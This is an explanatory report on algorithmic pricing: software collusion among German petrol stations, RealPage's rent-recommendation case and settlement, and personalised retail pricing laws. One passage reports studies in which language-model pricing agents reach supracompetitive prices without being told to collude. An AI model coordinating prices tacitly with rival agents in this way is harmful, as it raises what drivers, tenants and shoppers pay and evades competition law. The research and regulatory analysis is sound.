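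Results also depend on the set-up. Calvano and colleagues varied one feature at a time, and the index stayed at 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, and at 70% when demand fluctuated strongly. It dropped below 60% when a firm entered and left the market at random, and price cuts were then profitable fairly often. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists further objections from other researchers. Abada and colleagues found that more advanced algorithms earn more than Q-learning without colluding. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning programs do not price collusively when trained outside the market where they operate. Much therefore depends on whether programs keep learning after release, as German suppliers advertise that theirs do.

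A deeper objection is that the high prices may be a mistake. Abada and Lambin argue that the programs stop experimenting too early, before they discover that lower prices would earn them more. Drivers pay too much either way, but a mistake should not last as long, since a firm could earn more by switching to a better program. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of the main run's sessions, neither program could have done better against the other, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit by not choosing the best response. So, at least once the programs had settled, a rival with a better program would have gained little by undercutting them. Another possible sign of a mistake is harder to answer. Epivent and Lambin found that the programs respond to a rival's price rise with the same sort of price war as to a cut, which is a strange way to enforce a high price.

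Firms can now hand their pricing to a large language model, which starts with general knowledge instead of an empty table. If such a model prices sensibly from the start, the objection about slow learning is much weaker. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer claim to have run the first experiments on pricing by such models. They asked whether agents built on language models reach supracompetitive prices (above what sellers would charge if each acted alone), whether the agents do so without instructions to collude, and how. Later researchers accept that such collusion can arise and study how robust it is.

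*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies agents that differ, as they would if rival firms chose their own models and instructions. In its model, collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other. In the two-station example, the impatient station would care more about today's extra €60 and less about the €100 a day it loses later. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which also mixes different language models, notes that most of this research covers only two sellers, whereas theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as sellers are added. Two-seller markets are fairly common in petrol, though, because drivers won't go far to save a few cents.

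The owner's decision whether to use the software is also a kind of checkpoint, which simulations leave out. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm, and in one version they could override its recommended prices. There was only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion. People are often reluctant to trust an algorithm, so simulations may overstate the risk of collusion. But this reluctance helps only while it lasts, and Clark and Ershov report that, according to the software's developers, a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention.

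### Why competition law may not reach it

Two station managers who agree on a price by telephone break the law in most countries, but if each independently buys pricing software and the two programs settle on the same price, there may be no agreement to prosecute. American law and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both require some form of agreement or concerted conduct between firms. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting such software unilaterally would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment left no messages or other trace of concerted action.

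The law focuses on agreements because high prices can have innocent causes, such as high costs, and a court cannot easily order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Tolerating coordination without an agreement, which lawyers and economists call *tacit collusion*, also seemed to do little harm, because people are bad at it. In early laboratory experiments, human sellers often managed it in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Four programs reached an index of 56%, which suggests that software may do better, although some later experiments also found more coordination among people than the early ones had.

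Investigators can examine and test a pricing program in ways they can't with a human seller. Harrington has proposed inspecting the code for rules that sustain high prices, while Hartline and colleagues have designed a statistical test of the prices a program produces. Clark and Ershov suggest simulating a price cut by a rival before a program goes on sale and flagging the program if it retaliates. This test could easily mislead, because a fiercely competitive station would also match a price cut at once. A program that colludes with its usual rival may also look harmless against the tester's, as the fall to 20% among newly paired programs suggests. A better test would run the programs that compete in a local market against each other, which requires knowing which stations use which programs. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software for this reason.

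In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, considered two stronger measures. In cases of prohibited conduct, firms might have to prove that their algorithm had not contributed to it, and suppliers of pricing software might share the liability. The Commission wanted more evidence first.

### Limits on when prices may rise

A regulator that cannot prohibit a high price as collusive could still restrict how often, or when, software changes it. Conjeaud and colleagues modelled the effect of timing with two Q-learning programs that change prices at random moments. The parameter q is the probability that when one program changes its price, the other does so at the same moment. Programs with no memory of past prices colluded only when q was high, as did programs with access only to their rival's average price since their own last update. But programs with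 access to the rival's current price colluded at every value of q. This last version is the closest to petrol stations in Germany, where every current price is public.

Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that a regulator might reduce collusion by making the timing of price changes more random, and that rules that make firms change prices at the same time are risky. Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has imposed such a rule since 2001, requiring stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, so that drivers can follow the market more easily. Australia's competition authority and academics have disputed its effect ever since, though Conjeaud and colleagues think most of the academic evidence points to higher prices and tacit collusion. They contrast it with Germany's transparency scheme, which publishes prices without making stations change them together. Montag and colleagues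 found that the German scheme was good for competition.

Germany has since moved some way towards the Australian approach. Since 1 April 2026, its stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The government wanted lower prices and more transparency. However, because a station that cuts its price cannot raise it again until the next noon, a program that maximises profit has a reason to raise the price a long way at noon and then lower it in small steps.

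Two research institutes, ZEW in Mannheim and DICE in Düsseldorf, compared the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after it. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reported that margins on petrol rose by about 6 cents a litre, or €3 on a 50-litre tank. The data covered about 15,000 stations, according to auto motor und sport's *12-Uhr-Regel beim Tanken*. The comparison had no control group and covered only four weeks, at a time when a war had unsettled fuel markets. If wholesale prices fell and stations were slow to follow, margins would have widened even without the rule. The researchers gave no figure for diesel margins because wholesale diesel prices had swung too much.

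The daily pattern is clearer. Before the rule, prices peaked seven or eight times a day, as Bentzien (2026), in *Ökonomen*, reported. Now they peak once, at noon, stay high into the evening and are lowest in the morning. A price-comparison app measured the gap between each day's highest and lowest price, and auto motor und sport's *Sonst droht Mega-Mehrpreis* (2026) published the results:

| Fuel | Typical gap in March 2026 | Typical gap in June 2026 |
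|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 6 cents a litre | 26–28 cents a litre |
| Petrol | 6 cents a litre | 21–22 cents a litre |

The diesel gap grew from 11 cents in the second week of April to 17 at the end of the month and 22 in mid-May. A single change in wholesale prices is unlikely to have caused such a steady increase. Stations, or their software, seem to have gradually found out how high the noon price could go. Drivers who can fill up in the morning may well have gained, while those who need fuel at lunchtime have surely lost. The net effect depends on how much fuel people buy at each hour, which price data do not record. The federal government's first evaluation, as reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, though prices now changed only six or seven times a day.

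Some stations also ignored the rule. A press release, lifePR's *Esso erhöht am häufigsten nach 12:30 Uhr die Preise* (2026), reports 14,340 forbidden price rises, excluding any within half an hour of noon. Aral, the largest chain, made only 24 of them. Forbidden rises were especially common on 30 April, the day before a temporary cut in fuel tax, so those stations were starting from a higher price when they passed on the tax cut. The ZEW and DICE researchers also found that small chains and independent stations had raised their margins more than the large chains. Justus Haucap, the director of DICE, thinks the large chains were more careful because they are more likely to face an antitrust investigation. If he is right, the threat of investigation may restrain prices even where the competition authority could not prove an agreement.

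The independents nevertheless dislike the rule. In a survey by their trade association, about two thirds wanted to abolish it, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend*, and many reported trouble putting it into practice. No evaluation has yet compared stations that use pricing software with stations that don't, so it is unclear whether the rule made algorithmic coordination easier or only gave every station the same reason to charge more at noon. The method of Assad and colleagues could identify the stations that use the software. On 23 September 2026, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* reported that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states in federal lawmaking, was taking up whether to abolish the rule.

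## Apartment rents: software recommends, landlords approve

Many American landlords are known to use the same supplier of pricing software, whereas researchers studying German petrol stations had to infer which ones used such software and could not see whether neighbours shared a supplier. RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents, and by its own estimate it controls at least 80% of the market for such software. Recommendations normally need prior approval from someone on the landlord's staff, but the US government argued that RealPage had made them much easier to accept than to reject.

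Most of the evidence comes from the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against RealPage. The federal government and eight states sued the company in August 2024. In January 2025 two more states joined the suit, and the plaintiffs added six landlords as defendants. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes RealPage's internal documents, its training material and testimony by its customers. RealPage settled with the government before trial without admitting anything, so the complaint's account of the software and the company's conduct remains an allegation.

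### From lease data to a recommended rent

RealPage's main products were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. Landlords who license them send RealPage private data every night. Anyone can look up an advertised rent, but not what tenants actually pay after discounts, what they agreed to when they renewed, or when their leases end. According to the Department of Justice, landlords price about 3 million apartments with the two products. RealPage's other software, which landlords use for tasks such as tracking leases, gave it access to data on more than 16 million.

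According to the complaint, AI Revenue Management works in three stages. RealPage first trains statistical models on millions of leases and rental applications to predict supply and demand. It retrains them three or four times a year and applies the same learned parameters to all its clients across the country.

In the second stage, which runs every night, the software recommends a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building. It picks comparable buildings nearby and finds the lowest and highest rents their tenants actually pay. It then forecasts how many leases the landlord should have signed by now. If actual leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommends a change in rent. It sets the size of the change by estimating how many tenants each possible rent would win or lose. Even when leasing is on track, it recommends a rise if rents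 at the comparable buildings have gone up. It never recommends a rent below the lowest in the comparison group, but it can recommend one above the highest.

The third stage starts after the landlord's staff have settled the floor plan's rent. The software converts that rent into a price for each apartment, move-in date and lease length. If too many leases would end in the same month a year from now, it charges more for a 12-month lease, so that some tenants choose 11 or 13 months and fewer apartments fall vacant together. It does not offer a discount for leases that end in a month when few others do.

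An invented example shows why it matters that neighbouring landlords use the same software. Two similar buildings on one street each have 100 apartments and can charge rent of $2,000 or $2,100 a month per apartment. The table shows how many apartments the first building lets and its monthly income.

| First building's rent | Second building charges $2,000 | Second building charges $2,100 |
|---|---|---|
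| $2,000 | 95 let, $190,000 | 100 let, $200,000 |
| $2,100 | 88 let, $184,800 | 94 let, $197,400 |

Each building earns more at $2,000 than at $2,100, whatever the other charges, so if they compete, both charge $2,000 and earn $190,000 each. If both charged $2,100, each would earn $7,400 more, but either could then earn another $2,600 by cutting its rent and filling its last six apartments. To keep rents at $2,100, each landlord needs some assurance that the other will not cut, and something to restrain its own staff from doing so. The government alleges that RealPage supplied both. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

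### The morning review

According to the Department of Justice, a property manager reviews the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. For each floor plan, the manager can accept the new rent, keep yesterday's or enter a different one. The manager can approve all the recommendations at once, but has to reject them one by one and give a written reason each time. RealPage told its customers that preferring another rent was not enough, and that the reason had to be a factor the model had no data on, such as building work nearby. If a building has eight floor plans and each reason takes five minutes to write, rejecting every recommendation takes 40 minutes a morning, compared with a few seconds to accept them all.

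The reasons went to a pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee. If the manager wanted to lower a rent that the model recommended raising, the adviser stopped the process and took the dispute to the manager's boss. A customer told RealPage that its design made it hard to do anything except accept its recommendations. Landlords who used the advisers also agreed to change leasing agents' commissions to encourage revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue instead of occupancy. Both changes weakened any reason local staff had to cut a rent to fill an empty apartment.

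A person could therefore see every recommendation, which is far better coverage than most checkpoints achieve, but people were reluctant to refuse. Advisers in the Polish employment offices had the same problem. They were formally allowed to overrule the algorithm, but their managers discouraged it.

RealPage also allegedly pressed landlords to give up the morning review. Its software has an *auto-accept* setting, which approves any recommendation within set bounds. The default bounds were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. A partial version applies larger recommendations up to the bound, so if the daily bound is 4% and the software recommends a 5% rise, the rent goes up by 4%. Auto-accept replaces prior approval with a rather loose limit, which restricts how fast a rent can change but sets no maximum rent. Four consecutive weekly rises of 8% would add 36%.

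RealPage's guidance told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new customer joined. Its training material described the aim of building enough trust that customers would eventually let the software accept everything. If a landlord refused, advisers were to suggest turning the setting on with bounds of 0%. At 0% it approves no changes, but the adviser could next discuss widening the bounds.

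How often landlords followed the software is hard to judge. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 was 40–50%, so managers seem to have departed from the software about half the time. The Department of Justice replies that nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%. But if the software recommends $2,040 and the manager keeps yesterday's $2,000, the final rent is only 2% below the recommendation. It would count as influenced by the software under the wider bands, even though the manager rejected the increase. Small increases that managers do accept, however, add up over months, and daily acceptance rates don't measure this.

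The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether overrides set rents above or below the recommendation. At a meeting of RealPage's users in May 2021, one landlord's representative said that the model was too slow at about a third of the buildings they managed, and that they were charging more than it recommended there. Such overrides don't benefit tenants. According to the complaint, even a landlord who rejected every recommendation would still have used rivals' data, because the software drew on it again when it converted floor-plan rents into prices for individual apartments.

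### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its terms are in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), and the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains them. The main ones answer particular allegations in the complaint:

| Alleged practice | What RealPage must now do |
|---|---|
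| Used rivals' private data in each night's recommendation | Use only the owner's own private data and public data, with a few exceptions |
| Trained its models on recent leases | Train only on private data that is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Made rejection slow and sent disputes to the manager's boss | Not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides, or offer incentives to accept |
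| Supplied default bounds for auto-accept | Require each landlord to set its own bounds |
| Would go above the highest comparable rent but not below the lowest | Let landlords allow recommendations as far below the range as above it |
| Limited price falls more tightly than rises | Make limits on daily changes symmetrical, at a percentage the landlord chooses |

The models also may not identify price effects for any area smaller than a state. The government selects a monitor, whom RealPage must pay for three years from the approval of the monitor's work plan. The government can extend this period by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government may end it after four.

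There are two narrow exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same data for rival buildings. RealPage may also keep using the market surveys it carried out before 30 September 2024, in which its staff telephoned landlords to ask about rents and vacancies.

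The settlement's terms on overrides restore the human review that the complaint described as compromised, but they give staff no new reason to reject a recommendation on a tenant's behalf. Landlords may still record in the software why staff rejected a recommendation, so a head office can keep asking for written reasons. Landlords that use auto-accept can still set its bounds as wide as they like. Control has moved from RealPage to its customers, who also gain from higher rents. If the settlement lowers rents, it will probably be because the software no longer has data on what nearby buildings actually charge.

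A judge must approve a federal antitrust settlement before it becomes final. After the public has had at least 60 days to comment, the judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest, a much narrower question than whether it is the best remedy available. Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported on 1 May that the government had told the court the deal fully resolved the problem. In a notice dated 8 May, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), the Department of Justice announced its reply to eight public comments, none of which had changed its position.

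Ten days later, on 18 May, MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval, though its summary called it "preliminary". Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the next day that the federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal. "Preliminary" was probably a mistake, because the Department of Justice (2026) described the judgment as "entered" in a court filing of 6 July. RealPage presented the settlement as a chance to move forward with clarity, and National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* also carried a complaint about misinformation over how the software worked.

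### Doubts about the settlement

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stronger competition law, was one of the critics. Its first doubt is about data that landlords enter themselves. If a landlord learns its rivals' plans by telephone and enters them, RealPage is still allowed to use them to recommend that landlord's rents. The Institute believes that RealPage may also train its models on such data, but one of the Department of Justice's terms forbids this. The Institute is right about the nightly recommendations, though, and the complaint gives many examples of landlords exchanging this kind of information. In September 2021, a property manager at Cortland, one of the defendants, rang two competitors for their rents before deciding how to respond to YieldStar's recommendation.

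The Institute also found an ambiguity in the settlement's definition of a rival's property. The definition could be read to let RealPage keep pooling the private data of all the landlords who license its software, and to exclude only everyone else's. The Institute thinks this reading is probably wrong, and the Department of Justice explained that the term limits each recommendation to public data and the owner's own private data. But companies have an incentive to adopt the most convenient reading of a settlement, and the Institute points to the government's long struggle to enforce its 2010 agreement with Ticketmaster.

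The American Antitrust Institute's most serious objection is that software can coordinate rents without any private data. If RealPage recommended a 20% rise to every customer in a city, each landlord would guess that its rivals had received similar advice and might feel safe raising rents by 10%. Rents would then rise even though no landlord had accepted the recommendation. The institute therefore asked the government to keep checking rents in the affected cities and to reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. That would test the settlement by its effect on rents, whereas a monitor who reads code and interviews staff can establish only that RealPage is complying with it.

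The objection is weaker where landlords use the software less, because a landlord's guess about its rivals is then less reliable. Settlements with landlords may help here. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, agreed in August 2025 to stop using software that relies on rivals' sensitive data. Courthouse News reported that the company had also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, or about $8.50 for each apartment it manages, though some of those apartments are in other states.

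The proposed terms for Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, are stricter in places than RealPage's. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed with the proposal in July 2026, sets them out. Willow Bridge may not pool data from different clients, even to train its own software, or agree with a competing manager to use a particular product. If it buys software from outside, the supplier must certify that the product complies, or Willow Bridge will get a monitor.

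### How much did renters pay?

According to the complaint, a landlord told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar, and that it had brought its competitors' rents up too. Nobody compared these buildings with similar ones that did not use the software, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to YieldStar rather than a rising market.

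In a national study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords who used pricing software adjusted their rents more quickly to the market. The American Antitrust Institute cites their evidence that rents fell sooner in slack periods where more landlords used it. This counts against the government's allegation that RealPage's software discouraged rent cuts in weak markets. But Calder-Wang and Kim also tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by landlords who share software maximising their joint profit. The joint-profit explanation fitted better, and they estimated the resulting increase at about $25 a month per apartment.

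The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, published a much higher estimate in December 2024. It calculated that coordination through pricing algorithms cost tenants an average of $70 a month in the affected apartments, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. RealPage disputes this. Those figures imply about 4.5 million apartments, 50% more than the 3 million given in the complaint for YieldStar and AI Revenue Management. An increase of $25 a month on 3 million apartments would total $0.9 billion a year. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been if the landlords had competed, which nobody can observe, so a fourfold range is not surprising.

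The software's effect on rents is also hard to separate from the effect of landlords talking to each other. In the chat at the May 2021 users' meeting, representatives of fifteen landlords shared their plans for renewals and discounts within about fifteen minutes. The complaint also describes emails and telephone calls between rivals' revenue managers. If those conversations raised rents, an estimate that attributes the whole increase to the software is too high, and a law against the software would solve only part of the problem.

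### Bans, and the argument that a recommendation is speech

Several American cities and states have passed their own laws without waiting for the federal case to finish. San Francisco banned rent software that uses rivals' private data in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis also passed bans. New York State's law took effect in December 2025, and New Jersey's is due to follow in July 2027. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, is broader and applies to pricing software in any industry. It forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The ban on coercion directly protects human approval, since an approver who is coerced is not exercising judgment.

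State laws matter more because federal law leaves a gap. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case that hotel guests had brought against several Las Vegas hotels licensing the same pricing software. The hotels had each bought the software separately and remained free to reject its recommendations, and the claim that reached the appeals court did not depend on their pooling confidential data. The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting the guests, argues that shared pricing rules can break the law even without shared data. The government's allegations against RealPage were stronger than the guests' because they included both pooled private data and pressure not to override recommendations. After the settlement, RealPage's software should be much more like the hotels', so a new federal case against it would be harder to win.

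RealPage challenged New York's law in federal court in *RealPage v. James*. It argued that a recommended rent is speech and that the state was suppressing it, even where the software used only public data. On 29 September 2026 the court treated the recommendations as commercial speech that the First Amendment protects. American courts let a state restrict truthful commercial speech about a lawful activity only if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and is no broader than it needs to be. A ban that covers only private data, or only coercion, should therefore be easier to defend than one that covers every recommendation. The state also needs evidence that its law reduces a real harm, so the disputed rent estimates now matter legally as they did not before.

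The free-speech argument is most convincing when a person reads the software's advice and decides what to do with it. It is less convincing for auto-accept, where the software's output changes the rent without anyone reading it, and a state could reasonably say it is regulating price-setting.

No one has yet measured how the bans affect rents. Simply comparing cities with and without a ban would now be misleading, because the federal settlement required RealPage to change its software nationwide. Cities without a ban no longer show what rents would have been under the old software. It would be better to compare buildings that used the software with buildings in the same city that never did, before and after the change. Researchers would need to know which buildings used it, and RealPage and its customers hold the most reliable records.

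## Personalised prices in shops and airlines: disclosure laws and public objection

*Personalised pricing* software uses data about shoppers to charge them different prices for the same item, and its opponents call the practice surveillance pricing. *Dynamic pricing* changes a price over time, for example when demand rises, but may still charge everyone the same price at any given moment. Shoppers have no equivalent of the property manager's morning review of recommended rents. The seller's managers can switch the software off, but they benefit when it increases earnings. American law barely restricted personalised prices until 2025, so the main constraint was whether the public would accept them.

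### Fairness as a limit on profit

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, argued that customers' sense of fairness affects what firms do for profit. They surveyed people by telephone about invented cases, including a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. According to McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, 82% of respondents rated this unfair or very unfair. Most people also objected to a shop auctioning its last popular doll just before Christmas. However, most thought a grocer could pass on a higher wholesale price, according to Kwak's *Econ 101*.

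The researchers concluded that people accept a price rise that protects a firm's existing profit, and even accept a firm keeping its price when its costs fall. But they found that people object when a firm uses a rise in demand to charge more. Kwak quotes the underlying rule that nobody should gain by "simply imposing an equivalent loss on another".

Profit-maximising software makes no such distinction. The shop in the earlier example sells a product for 6 when it costs 2. If the cost rises to 3, the most profitable price becomes 6.50. If demand rises instead, so that customers buy 120 − 10p units, the most profitable price becomes 7. The survey's respondents would probably accept the increase to 6.50 and resent the increase to 7. But after the rise in demand the shop would earn 240 at the old price and 250 at the new one, so it would lose money by raising the price if resentment drove away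 more than one in 25 of the customers who would otherwise pay 7. Mild resentment can therefore deter a firm if its managers expect it. Software that learns from daily sales would detect the resentment only after customers had left, and might well attribute the loss to something else.

Companies sometimes call this kind of acceptance a *social licence to operate*, a phrase the mining industry popularised in the late 1990s for the consent of people living near a mine. The phrase is vague because nobody issues the licence or writes down its conditions, and it is hard to tell when a firm has lost it. A firm can claim to have one when nobody is protesting, even if people don't protest only because they don't know what the firm is doing. Cases in which people did object are more informative.

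### Instacart, Wendy's and Delta

In 2022 Instacart, an American app for ordering groceries from local shops, bought Eversight, a company whose AI software tests prices. The tests let retailers find out how much customers would pay. Instacart and the retailers could stop the tests at any time, but had little reason to while shoppers did not know about them.

In September 2025, Consumer Reports, which tests products for consumers, and two campaigning groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, ran five controlled experiments to compare prices (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2026). They recruited 437 volunteers, who put the same products from the same shop into their carts at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price.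 At one shop in Seattle, a box of crackers was priced at $3.99 for some volunteers and $4.89 for others, 23% more (6abc, *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments*, 2025).

The experiments showed that prices differed between people, but not why. According to CBS (2025), Instacart replied that its prices never changed in real time, that shops had long tested prices in their physical stores, and that ten retailers were doing so in the app. If the software assigned prices at random, nobody paid more because of who they were. Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) warned that the price tests could cost a family more than $1,000 a year. That would require the same family to get the higher prices week after week, but random differences would mostly cancel out.

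The report came out on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended its pricing tests 13 days later, according to the Associated Press story *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Fortune, 2025). Consumer Reports credits its own investigation in *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). The prospect of a federal case may have mattered more than the public outcry.

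The hamburger chain Wendy's retreated even faster. In February 2024 its chief executive told investors that it would start testing dynamic pricing as early as 2025. The press took this to mean higher prices at busy times, a competitor mocked the plan, and within days Wendy's said it would not raise prices when demand was highest. It gave up little, since it had not begun the tests.

Delta Air Lines conceded even less. Its president told investors in July 2025 that AI would help set many more of its domestic fares by the end of the year. Three senators asked whether the airline meant to charge each passenger the most that passenger would pay. Delta replied that it had never used personal data to set individual fares and had no plans to, and it kept the software. Passengers can't verify this claim, because fares on the same flight already vary with the booking date and the number of seats left.

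### Why surge pricing survived

Ride-hailing apps raise fares when passengers outnumber available drivers, much as a shop might raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. People have complained about these surge prices for more than a decade. In 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to limit them during emergencies, but otherwise continued to charge them. According to National Law Review, platforms that charge more when demand rises defend the practice as ordinary supply and demand.

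| Practice | How people found out | Where else they could go | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendy's dynamic prices | The company told investors | Other restaurants nearby | Wendy's ruled out higher prices at busy times |
| Instacart's price tests | Volunteers compared screens | The shop itself, or another app | Instacart ended the tests after 13 days |
| Delta's AI-assisted fares | The company told investors | Other airlines, on some routes | Delta kept the software and disclaimed personal data |
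| Surge pricing for rides | The app shows a higher fare | Often an app that does the same | It continues, with limits in some emergencies |

In all four cases people could learn of the practice, and someone with influence organised the objection. The cases differ most in how easily customers could go elsewhere. A Wendy's customer could walk to another restaurant, but a passenger who leaves Uber at midnight on New Year's Eve will probably find that Lyft is surging too. Four cases are too few to tell whether this or something else explains the different outcomes. Surge pricing also has a better justification than charging more for shovels, because higher fares can bring more drivers onto the road, while the store's shovels are already in stock.

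People may also get used to a practice. *What Makes a Price Fair* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) studies how the prices people have seen before affect what they consider fair. If past prices do shape people's sense of fairness, objections are most effective when a practice is new. Well-known cases of firms retreating also make social consent look more effective than it is, because a firm that personalises prices without anyone noticing never has to retreat.

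### New York's notice

A disclosure law should at least make personalised pricing visible. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, the first law of its kind in the country, took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). The Act's text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025), requires a business that sets a price with an algorithm using the buyer's personal data to display this notice beside the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device.

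The law exempts insurers, many financial firms, and discounts that a business offers existing subscribers on their contract price. It also exempts location data that taxi and ride-hailing services use only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration. The attorney general enforces the law and must first send a letter setting a deadline to correct the breach. A business faces court and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation only if it continues the breach after the deadline. A firm that considers only money would therefore lose nothing by waiting for the letter.

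The National Retail Federation, a trade body, challenged the law as compelled speech before it took effect. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit, holding that a state may require a commercial disclosure that is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In September 2026, a New York court applied a stricter test to the state's ban on rent recommendations, treating the recommendations as protected speech.

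On 8 January 2026 the attorney general wrote to Instacart to question whether its disclosures were clear and conspicuous, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. Her office considers a price personalised if an algorithm uses a consumer's behaviour and other personal data to help set it. It is less clear whether a purely random price test counts. The software has to record which shopper got which price, and a record tied to an account or a phone is personal data, but that data may play no part in choosing the price.

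Disclosure is a weak remedy if buyers ignore it. The OECD tested this in a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021. Notices about personalised pricing did little to help participants recognise or understand it, and had no significant effect on what they bought. The New York notice may do better because of its blunt wording, but it doesn't show which data the seller used or whether the buyer is paying more or less than other people.

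A notice may still affect firms, because journalists, campaigners and officials can use it to find out which sellers personalise their prices. The easiest way to measure the effect on prices would be to compare what the same apps charged in New York and in neighbouring states before and after November 2025. Instacart is a poor candidate because it ended its tests six weeks after the law took effect.

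### The case for charging people different prices

Economists often defend personalised prices by arguing that they let sellers serve people whom a single price would exclude. *Limits on Surveillance Pricing*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, gives the example of a coupon for a product that a customer has not bought for several months. If the customer buys the product only because of the coupon, both the shop and the customer gain.

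If the shop whose product costs it 2 charges everyone 6, people who would pay only 4 or 5 won't buy. The table compares this single price with two personalised schemes, assuming the software knows roughly what each buyer would pay.

| Prices | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for everyone | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| 6, or 4 for buyers who would not pay 6 | 60 | 200 | 100 |
| 8, 6 or 4, depending on the buyer | 60 | 240 | 60 |

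Adding a price of 4 helps the shop and its buyers. But the shop can use the same data to identify buyers who would pay 8, and software that maximises profit will charge them that. Buyers as a whole are then worse off than under the single price. The 20 sales at 4 give a gain of 20 to buyers the single price would have excluded, but the buyers who now pay 8 lose 40.

The best field evidence, a pricing experiment that the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, shows a similar pattern. Personalised prices would reduce the total surplus of the site's customers, who are employers, but more than 60% of them would pay less than under the best single price. In the Bronx Times article *Governor Hochul*, the sponsors of a New York bill blame personal data for an 84% rise in ZipRecruiter's profits. On Dubé and Misra's figures, a better single price raised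 profits by 55% and personalisation raised them a further 19%, which compounds to 84%. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on personal data.

Whether the cheaper prices go to poorer people depends on why some buyers are willing to pay more. A rich shopper may pay more because the money matters less to them, but a poor one may do so because the nearest alternative is two bus rides away. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* gives the example of a neighbourhood with poor transport and few grocers, where people may keep ordering deliveries even at a higher price. It also suggests that a retailer might not offer a discount on nappies to a parent who buys baby products online in the middle of the night.

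### Bans with room for discounts

Lawmakers have generally tried to forbid personalised price increases while allowing personalised discounts. Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act, in force since 1 October 2026, covers grocery delivery services and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet. These businesses may not use personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax, which means most groceries but not restaurant meals (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026). They also may not use data on protected characteristics, such as race, to deny someone an advantage that others receive on any consumer goods or services they sell.

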